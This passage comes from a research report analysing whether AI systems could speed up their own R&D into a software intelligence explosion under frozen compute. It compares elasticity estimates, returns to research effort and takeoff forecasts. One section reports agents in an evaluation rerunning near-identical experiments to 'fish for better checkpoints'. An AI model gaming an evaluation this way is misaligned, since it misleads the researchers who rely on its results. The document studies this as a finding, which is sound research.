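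A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. The researchers also gave Claude Fable 5 the records of pilot runs and asked it to improve the scaffolding, but it repeated the agents' mistakes, such as relying heavily on a single example. This is a small piece of evidence against expecting AI systems to fix their own judgment through scaffolding.

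Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI systems had written them. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that members of the team were already known for their position in the debate on recursive self-improvement. But an evaluation by Epoch AI, which scored agents on measured performance instead of reviewers' opinions, had similar results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and at similar running times its legitimate part achieved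 only 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, which wasted experimental compute. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Human researchers would have to check work like this carefully, so it would take up their time as well as compute.

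GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did best by partly reconstructing the method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. They also think that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so these results may not hold for long.

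More compute does not obviously make up for poor judgment. In *RSI Arena*, the number of GPU-hours an agent used had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the model it trained and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that each used about 1,000. The ten agents differed in ability, so extra hours might still help any one of them, but the results show how much the quality of the researcher can matter.

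### Better researchers or more of them?

Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. The median guess was a sixfold speed-up if every researcher at a company matched its best one. With compute fixed and equal weights, the CES formula gives the number of extra researchers of the original quality that would have the same effect.

| σ | Extra labor needed for six times the research effort |
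|---|---|
| 0.71 | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 100-fold |
| 1 | 36-fold |

If the guess is right, better researchers could achieve what a much larger workforce of ordinary ones could not. This is probably because a good researcher gets more information from the same chips by asking a better question or designing a cleaner comparison.

Eight people's guesses are weak evidence for a number this large. The best researchers at a company may look more valuable than they are because they also get the best projects and the most compute, which not everyone could have. The survey also compared only human researchers, so it doesn't measure the gain from AI researchers becoming better than any human. But it does suggest that the results of the Kirgis and Epoch AI tests matter more for a compute freeze than the number of agents a company can run, since agents that abandon good ideas after a day would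 achieve less than the same number of good researchers.

### What extra labor can't speed up

Even excellent researchers have to wait for their experiments. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project in which an agent worked on new neural network designs for about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that time went to training or waiting for chips, and 10% to the agent's activity. An agent that thought infinitely fast would still have needed about nine weeks to finish the same experiments. In the *Athanor* project, the agents' reasoning took 3.6% of their time, so faster thinking would have saved an even smaller share. To finish much sooner, the agents would have had to find ways to run fewer or shorter experiments.

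The wait is much longer for the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A company that needs the result of one run before it plans the next therefore gets about four results a year. They mention that developers can get around this by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, or by training more efficiently, which lets them reach a given capability sooner. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company that only wants to match its old model can cut a 90-day run to nine days. It is unclear how much either approach can help.

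More chips wouldn't always help. In training, each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so a company can't make all of a run's adjustments at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more compute lets researchers run more series of experiments at the same time, but shortening each series takes better technology. Faster chips are one example, but they would not arrive in a freeze.

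Trammell also argues that a large workforce will duplicate work unless it has good ways to divide tasks. If 1,000 agents each choose at random from the same 1,000 promising experiments, they will cover about 632 of them, and more than a third of the runs will be repeats. With 10,000 agents, nine in ten runs will be repeats. A shared list would prevent the repeats, but the extra 9,000 agents would still have nothing useful to run.

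In Trammell's model, useful research input is the smaller of total input, such as the number of AI researchers, and the amount of research that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls the second quantity parallelization technology. Automation could raise it a lot at first, because new agents can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

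If parallelization technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models of a software intelligence explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could take longer or not happen. Nobody has good estimates of how fast it improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to find the group size at which adding more agents stops helping.

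Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what waiting does to the feedback loop as a whole. Many models treat AI progress as continuous, so that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In those models, capability can rise toward infinity at a definite date. Ord instead treats progress as a series of steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

t(n) = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)

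A(n) is capability after n trips around the loop, f is the gain from one trip, and T(n) is the time the nth trip takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. For example, if the first trip takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips take four years in total. If no trip can take less than, say, a week, only finitely many fit into four years, and capability stays finite however large the gains are.

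Ord doesn't expect real systems to reach infinity, but progress could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. If each generation takes three months and doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold in a year. If the four generations instead multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, it grows about 33,000-fold. For that to happen on a fixed stock of chips, each generation of AI researchers would have to improve on its predecessor by a much larger factor than the one before did, even as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

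## When does AI progress speed itself up on fixed compute?

Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers would speed up research once. For progress to keep accelerating after that, each algorithmic improvement has to add enough labor to find the next improvement sooner, even though it is harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes 75% as long, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress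 keeps slowing. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles.

### The growth equation

Most models of a software intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to R^λ / A^β. If the growth rate is constant, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time, and if it rises, each doubling takes less time than the last.

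The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. As before, λ accounts for the losses when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, there are no losses, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and researchers can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency doubled every 8 months while research effort doubled every 12, r would be 1.5. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is about 1.7 when progress accelerates and 0.63 when it slows.

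Once AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers that a fixed stock of inference chips can run is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues note that this is exactly true only if A measures inference efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to run a system of a given capability. If A measures training efficiency, a higher A makes the researchers more capable but not more numerous. The equation then works only if doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent.

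### Three conditions for runaway growth

Whitfill and Wu work out when the growth rate would rise without limit while compute stays fixed. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute. Their estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

If σ is above 1, abundant labor can substitute for experiments, so research effort eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

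At σ = 1, research effort is E^a × L^(1−a). Experimental compute, E, is fixed, so effort grows only as A^(1−a), and the growth rate is proportional to A^((1−a)λ−β). Progress accelerates if (1−a)λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1/(1−a). That threshold is 2 with equal weights and 3 with a compute weight of two-thirds.

If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Near that ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), which rises only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because progress would then keep accelerating even with a constant staff of human researchers and no AI labor. A negative β also fits badly with the past decade, when companies hired many more researchers every year but efficiency grew at a roughly steady rate.

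These conditions describe the long run. At any given moment, progress on fixed compute accelerates if a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by more than 1/r percent. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by 0.5% today for any σ. As labor grows, this effect shrinks if σ is below 1 and grows if σ is above 1. The table shows how high r must be for progress to accelerate.

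| σ | Labor as today | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2 | 17 | no r is enough |
| 0.83 | 2 | 5 | no r is enough |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.58 | 2 | 1.01 | 1 |

With σ below 1, progress can still accelerate until compute becomes the bottleneck. If r were 3 and the workforce grew gradually from its present size, progress would accelerate until labor had grown about 6-fold at σ = 0.71, or 32-fold at σ = 0.83. A workforce that jumped a thousandfold when AI systems took over the work would already be past both points, so the company would get the one-time speed-up and progress would then slow down.

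All of this assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute needed for experiments. If they reduce it as much as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, the condition is λ > β for any σ. As before, this doesn't help a company whose tests must be a fixed fraction of the size of its largest training run.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate of r draws on Epoch AI's work on several kinds of software. For computer vision, Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and got a central value of 1.4. Eth and Davidson also made an estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they caution is very rough.

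They then adjusted for what these figures leave out. They thought that better fine-tuning and scaffolding, which multiply the gains from better training, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware because researchers would have to work around a shortage of experiments. Both the upward and downward adjustments are judgments, and they are about as large as the differences between the original estimates.

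Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis, Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by the number of people publishing papers in each subfield. This misses ideas from neighboring subfields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision. Leaving out other researchers biases r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at the companies, in which case counting both would raise an estimate based on company data.

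*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the source of the newest estimate, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the output that AI systems produce per unit of compute on research tasks they can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

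Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r for efficiency at 1.07. The estimate of r for capability is 3.45, based on growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In a simulation that drew each input at random from a plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model omits experimental compute, so the result bears on whether AI labor could grow fast enough, but not on whether that labor would have the chips to test its ideas.

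| Field | Estimated by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | Epoch AI | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
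| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

For Ho and Whitfill's remaining subfield, reinforcement learning, the 90% interval for r runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models has no values below 1. At σ = 1 with equal weights, r would have to be above 2 for progress to speed itself up, and only the estimate for logic solvers is that high.

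### Why r may be lower in a freeze

Researchers estimated r from years when compute grew very quickly, so if they count only people as research input, they credit those people with discoveries that depended on more compute for experiments. For example, in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They put the gain in the efficiency of language models at about threefold a year. Counting only people gives an r of about 1.3. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls to about 0.96.

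Growing training runs may also have inflated the estimates, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. In Forethought's comparison, holding compute fixed lengthened efficiency's doubling time from about 7 months to 13. If Ho and Whitfill's r for language models fell by the same proportion, it would go from 1.89 to about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration in the most favorable case.

A stricter correction gives a much lower r. One of the four growth rates that Tadepalli combines, based on an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, includes only innovations that help equally at every size, and is about 9% a year. Dividing it by the growth in research staff would give an r of only about 0.1. This is probably too low for a freeze, because a company with large, fixed training runs could still discover methods that work especially well at that size. But it helps explain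 why the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's simulation, more than all the other inputs together.

The true value of r could also be higher than the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that most of the estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, and that a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Neither effect has been measured, so it is hard to say how far they would make up for compute no longer growing. In any case, r can't stay above 1 forever, because physics limits how much the chips can do.

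### One calculation with and without a compute limit

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if AI systems did all the research and compute didn't limit experiments. They average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

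If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency, then nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Efficiency would have risen 512-fold, compared with about 14-fold if every doubling had taken 4.5 months.

The value of 1.40 for λ is suspiciously high. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. Keeping the ratio but setting λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months.

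In the original calculation, infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into the two months after the 17. That can't happen, so the equation has to fail before those two months end. Ord shows that the infinity comes from assuming that the growth rate rises with a power of A. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A, progress would still accelerate, but A would never become infinite.

Suppose that compute is fixed, σ is 1, and experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds. AI labor then has a weight of one-third, so the effective λ falls from 1.40 to about 0.47. That is less than β, so each doubling takes about 1.46 times as long as the last.

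| | No compute limit | Compute weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Effective λ | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| β | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 14 months |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | more than 23 years |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Both columns start from a 4.5-month doubling time, which developers achieved while their compute was growing. Neither includes the jump in labor when AI systems take over the research. The second column also keeps the original λ and β, which Ho and Whitfill estimated without counting compute as an input.

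Ho and Whitfill make essentially the same adjustment. They put compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75% and use two-thirds as a central value, so at σ = 1 they multiply r by one-third. All their central estimates then fall below 1, with language models at 0.63 and computer vision at 0.42. The top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to just above 1. If the true r before the adjustment is 0.96, the value from the OpenAI figures, it falls to 0.32.

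With Chan and colleagues' values and σ = 1, progress accelerates only if the compute weight is below about 28%. Using the estimate for language models alone raises that limit to 47%. The bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for the weight, 59%, is above both limits. On these numbers, an explosion on fixed chips would require σ above 1, experiments that take less compute as algorithms improve, or r well above the central estimates.

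### Replacing the growth in compute

A freeze would also end the compute growth that produced much of the past decade's progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 set of simulations by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, software progress would have to double in speed after a freeze just to keep overall AI progress at its present pace.

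On fixed compute, the research effort behind software progress would grow more slowly, because the compute for experiments would stop growing too. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with a compute weight of two-thirds, growth in compute accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in research effort. To make up for losing that growth, research labor would have to grow about 30-fold every year. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the number of AI researchers that fixed chips could run would only triple each year. Research effort would then grow too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and efficiency would soon stop tripling.

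The most pessimistic assumption is that labor contributes nothing to algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model it this way in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with experimental compute as the only input. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and freezing compute would eventually stop the time horizon from growing. They call the assumption contestable and note that it rules out a software-only explosion from the start. The result therefore shows how much could depend on compute, but it isn't evidence that AI labor couldn't substitute for compute.

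Growing compute may make an explosion more likely than a freeze would, as Eth and Davidson suggest when they point out that hardware will probably not stay constant in reality. But steady exponential growth in chips does not by itself cause runaway growth. Total AI labor is the number of chips multiplied by their efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. Chips growing at a constant rate add the same amount to that sum every year, so the sum can keep rising only if the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising.

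Adding chips allows more research, which raises the growth rate of efficiency for a while. But if AI labor is too weak to sustain acceleration on fixed compute, efficiency settles at a constant rate of growth. (If the two sides of the condition are exactly equal, growing compute is enough to keep progress accelerating.) With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, a compute weight of two-thirds and compute growing 3.7-fold a year, efficiency would eventually double about every 2.5 months. That is nearly twice as fast as the 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation, though it isn't an explosion by the usual definition. If the company's compute stopped growing, each doubling would take 1.46 times as long as the one before.

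A sudden jump in AI labor could temporarily make up for the missing compute. Suppose that the workforce grows a thousandfold at the start of the freeze, without taking chips from experiments, and that λ is 1, β is 0.72 and the compute weight is two-thirds. At σ = 1, research effort rises tenfold, so the first doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. Progress then slows, with each doubling taking 1.31 times as long as the last, and returns to today's pace after about 13 months. By then efficiency has risen roughly 380-fold, compared with about 7-fold if progress had continued at today's pace.

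If σ were 0.71, the same workforce would raise research effort only about 2.5-fold, and progress would return to today's pace in less than half a year, after roughly a fourfold gain. Even the larger gain depends on the equation holding when doublings take two or three weeks, although a single large training run can take three months.

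## What do the forecasting models predict when compute is held constant?

Since early 2025, forecasters have built several models of how fast AI would progress once AI systems did most or all of the research. Most of these models hold compute constant from that point on, even though their builders expect companies to keep buying chips. The forecasts range from a decade of progress in one year to progress that eventually stops. Much of this difference comes from how the models treat experimental compute. Some forecasters assume that extra labor can partly replace it, others rely on better judgment about which experiments to run, and one deliberately leaves it out.

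### How much faster on the first day?

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought start from the scenario in Forethought's 2024 interviews, in which 30 AI copies replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast. Research labor increases 900-fold while compute for experiments stays constant. Labor then grows in proportion to the quality of the company's software, which includes data, fine-tuning and scaffolding as well as algorithms.

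The central case gives labor and experimental compute equal weight and sets σ at 1, so a shortage of chips slows research without capping it. Davidson himself had called that value "likely a bit too high" in his Forethought note four months earlier.

Three inputs matter most in the simulations: the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input's value at random from its own range.

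Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Their formula gives about 15. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress 5.5-fold, which is the square root of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers adds only another 2.8-fold because they duplicate some of each other's work. Estimates from Forethought's interviews were 10-fold when the question was about the total gain and 28-fold when it was about each source of gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. Weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

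To estimate r, they start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it in steps. Their definition of r already accounts for labor's share of research, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolding improve too | 4 |
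| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy improvements before 2030 | 1.2 |

The fourth and fifth steps adjust for a freeze in compute. For the fifth, Davidson and Houlden compare two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI's estimate was 9 months and OpenAI's was 16. OpenAI tracked a fixed level of capability, which left out methods that help only at larger scales. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

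The fourth step, from 4 to 3, may be too small. If experimental compute used to grow as fast as the research workforce, and the two are weighted equally, then compute accounted for half the growth in research effort, and r should fall by half, to 2. The remaining steps would then lower r to about 0.8. With a range of the same width around that value, the chance of acceleration drops from about 60% to about 40%.

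Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that companies can't run more of these than they could before. If the number of such experiments is the real input, it didn't grow in the past and so didn't contribute to past progress, and r needs no cut at this step. A cut of a quarter is a compromise between counting raw compute and counting frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ also differ in which of these they count.

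The third input is the least certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and cite an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Matching human learning would then mean a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, and they allow for anything from 100-fold to a millionfold. They allow for a further gain of 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold from improvements on human learning. For example, an AI system can study far more material than a person has time for, and copies of it can share what they learn directly.

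In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with r falling steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. The low end is a millionfold gain, compared with about 22,000-fold for the estimated trend from 2012 to 2023. Davidson and Houlden admit this part involves a lot of guesswork. They also note that r could fall much sooner if large improvements required huge experiments that a company with fixed compute could not run.

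### Three years of progress in one

The simulations give these chances of compressing several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A "year of progress" here means a year of total AI progress, from both compute and software, which Davidson and Houlden assume contributed equally. If compute is frozen, all progress must come from software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Total progress has increased effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, about tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold over three years. Software alone has increased it about 3.2-fold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gain would take six years.

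Software therefore has to average six times its recent pace to produce three years of progress in one, and 20 times its recent pace to produce ten. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of a value above 6 and a 17% chance of a value above 20. The full simulation produces almost the same probabilities. Over a single year, the runs that accelerate roughly balance the runs that slow down, so the headline results depend mainly on the initial speed-up.

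The choice of σ = 1 therefore matters a great deal. If σ is 0.71 with equal weights, 900 times the labor makes research only 4.8 times as fast, and unlimited labor makes it at most 5.7 times as fast. Both fall short of the sixfold average needed to fit three years of progress into one, so that could not happen unless experiments also needed less compute or became more informative. If σ is 0.83, the initial speed-up is about 10-fold, which is enough to fit three years of progress into one, but not ten.

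Davidson and Houlden tested other complications but kept σ at 1. In one variant, a company has to spend part of its software gains on shortening its training runs so that they don't delay the next generation of models. This hardly changes the chances. In another, AI systems gradually take over the research over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but compute grows during those five years, so the result isn't a forecast for a compute freeze. This variant also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

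Davidson's April 2025 estimate of 10 to 40% used a different threshold, a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. At tenfold a year, that is five years of total progress, or ten years of software progress, so software would have to average ten times its recent pace to reach it. His threshold falls between the two in the table.

In Davidson and Houlden's range, the initial speed-up has a 42% chance of being above 10, just above the top of Davidson's estimate. The difference makes sense because his estimate allows for a hard ceiling on research speed and the simulations do not. He stressed that his numbers were very tentative.

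### Can better judgment stretch a fixed supply of experiments?

The forecast behind AI 2027 predicts much faster progress on fixed compute. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start with an AI system that matches the best human coder but is much faster and cheaper. They assume it arrives in March 2027, as in their scenario, and that training compute does not grow afterwards. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people alone would take to reach it and how much AI systems would speed up that work.

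| Milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with people alone | Years people alone would need for the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

More than a century of human research would take about a year. The forecast is very uncertain, however, with an 80% range for the last milestone that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

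The first multiplier is only 5 because compute is limited. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They list several ways fast coding could make better use of the same chips. At present, a team given all of a company's chips would leave many idle while it wrote code. If writing code took almost no time, the company could give all its chips to its most valuable project, then move them to the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would speed up research 1.5- to 3-fold. They expect smaller gains from shrinking experiments, wasting less compute and testing more variables at once, and a small loss because copies of one system share the same blind spots. Together, these guesses give 5.8, which they lower to 5.

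The second multiplier depends partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, who guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. Their median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. People who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, so their research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Adjustments for having more researchers, better researchers and shared blind spots raise the multiplier to 26.

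This calculation implicitly assumes that the speed-up has no ceiling, but the poll results are consistent with one. With σ = 0.71 and a compute weight of 0.29, the CES formula also predicts a 40% pace on a tenth of the compute. For people who think 30 times as fast, it predicts a 6.5-fold speed-up, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 7. But it limits the speed-up to about 21-fold, which is below their multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher and far below the two multipliers that follow.

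They also tried two other methods. Adding up the individual sources of speed-up gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Starting from Forethought's interviews gave 24, and they were surprised that this was so close to 26. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations multiply by the same 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best one, a factor that comes from their survey of eight researchers.

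For the multiplier to rise from 25 to 250 and then 2,000, AI systems would have to become much better at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that without this improvement, hardware shortages and slow experiments would soon cause sharply diminishing returns. In their survey, better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 in the roughly sixfold gain from replacing median researchers with the best ones. They think the best possible AI system could be at least a thousand times better than top humans at this. Nobody has measured performance above the human range, so the higher multipliers depend on their judgment. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer acknowledging how much of the forecast was based on intuition.

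Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

### When judgment improves too slowly

An earlier model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, counting only labor as an input to software progress. In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which explicitly includes experimental compute. Adding experimental compute made the predicted arrival about a year later.

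The new model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Coding labor lets a company carry out experiments faster, but chips limit how many it can run, so better coding helps less and less. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up research after better coding has stopped helping.

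METR (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's assumption about labor and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas. The similarity can't extend to unlimited coding labor, because the model uses a finite research speed for that case, whereas under Cobb-Douglas the speed would have no limit. The forecasters are very unsure what that finite speed should be, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

The model normally lets compute grow, but the AI Futures Project also reports a test that is close to a freeze. It looks at what happens after AI systems take over all the research if only their taste improves, with no added compute and no further gains in coding. If each doubling in the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, the result is a "taste-only singularity". Whether this happens depends on three quantities:

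- how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

With median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no singularity. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of all simulations, they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the first three take about nine months at AI 2027's rate, and the next three take another three months. At the new median rate, the first three take about 15 months and the next three take 25.

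These percentages are only approximate predictions for a compute freeze. The test leaves out better coding, which would still help somewhat, and the limits of intelligence, which would slow progress a little. In the full model, some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls and superintelligence arrives only after compute has grown further.

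Lifland's version of the full model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised the second figure to 60% in his overall forecast, mainly for two reasons. The first is that AI systems could also automate the design and production of hardware, which a freeze would rule out. The second is that companies with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute. The model leaves out this switch, which would still be possible under a freeze.

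The model's forecast is more pessimistic than AI 2027's, in large part because it estimates that taste will improve more slowly. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures, and taste may not follow the same pattern. Agents showed poor judgment in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, but a few tests of current models cannot show how fast that judgment will improve.

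The AI Futures Project argues that taste is still a more natural measure than the one Davidson and Houlden use, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available but trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when full automation will arrive. In January 2026, the project corrected two of its published comparisons. The corrections put the superhuman coder slightly later and made the takeoff after it slightly slower.

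### What a freeze removes from the wider economy

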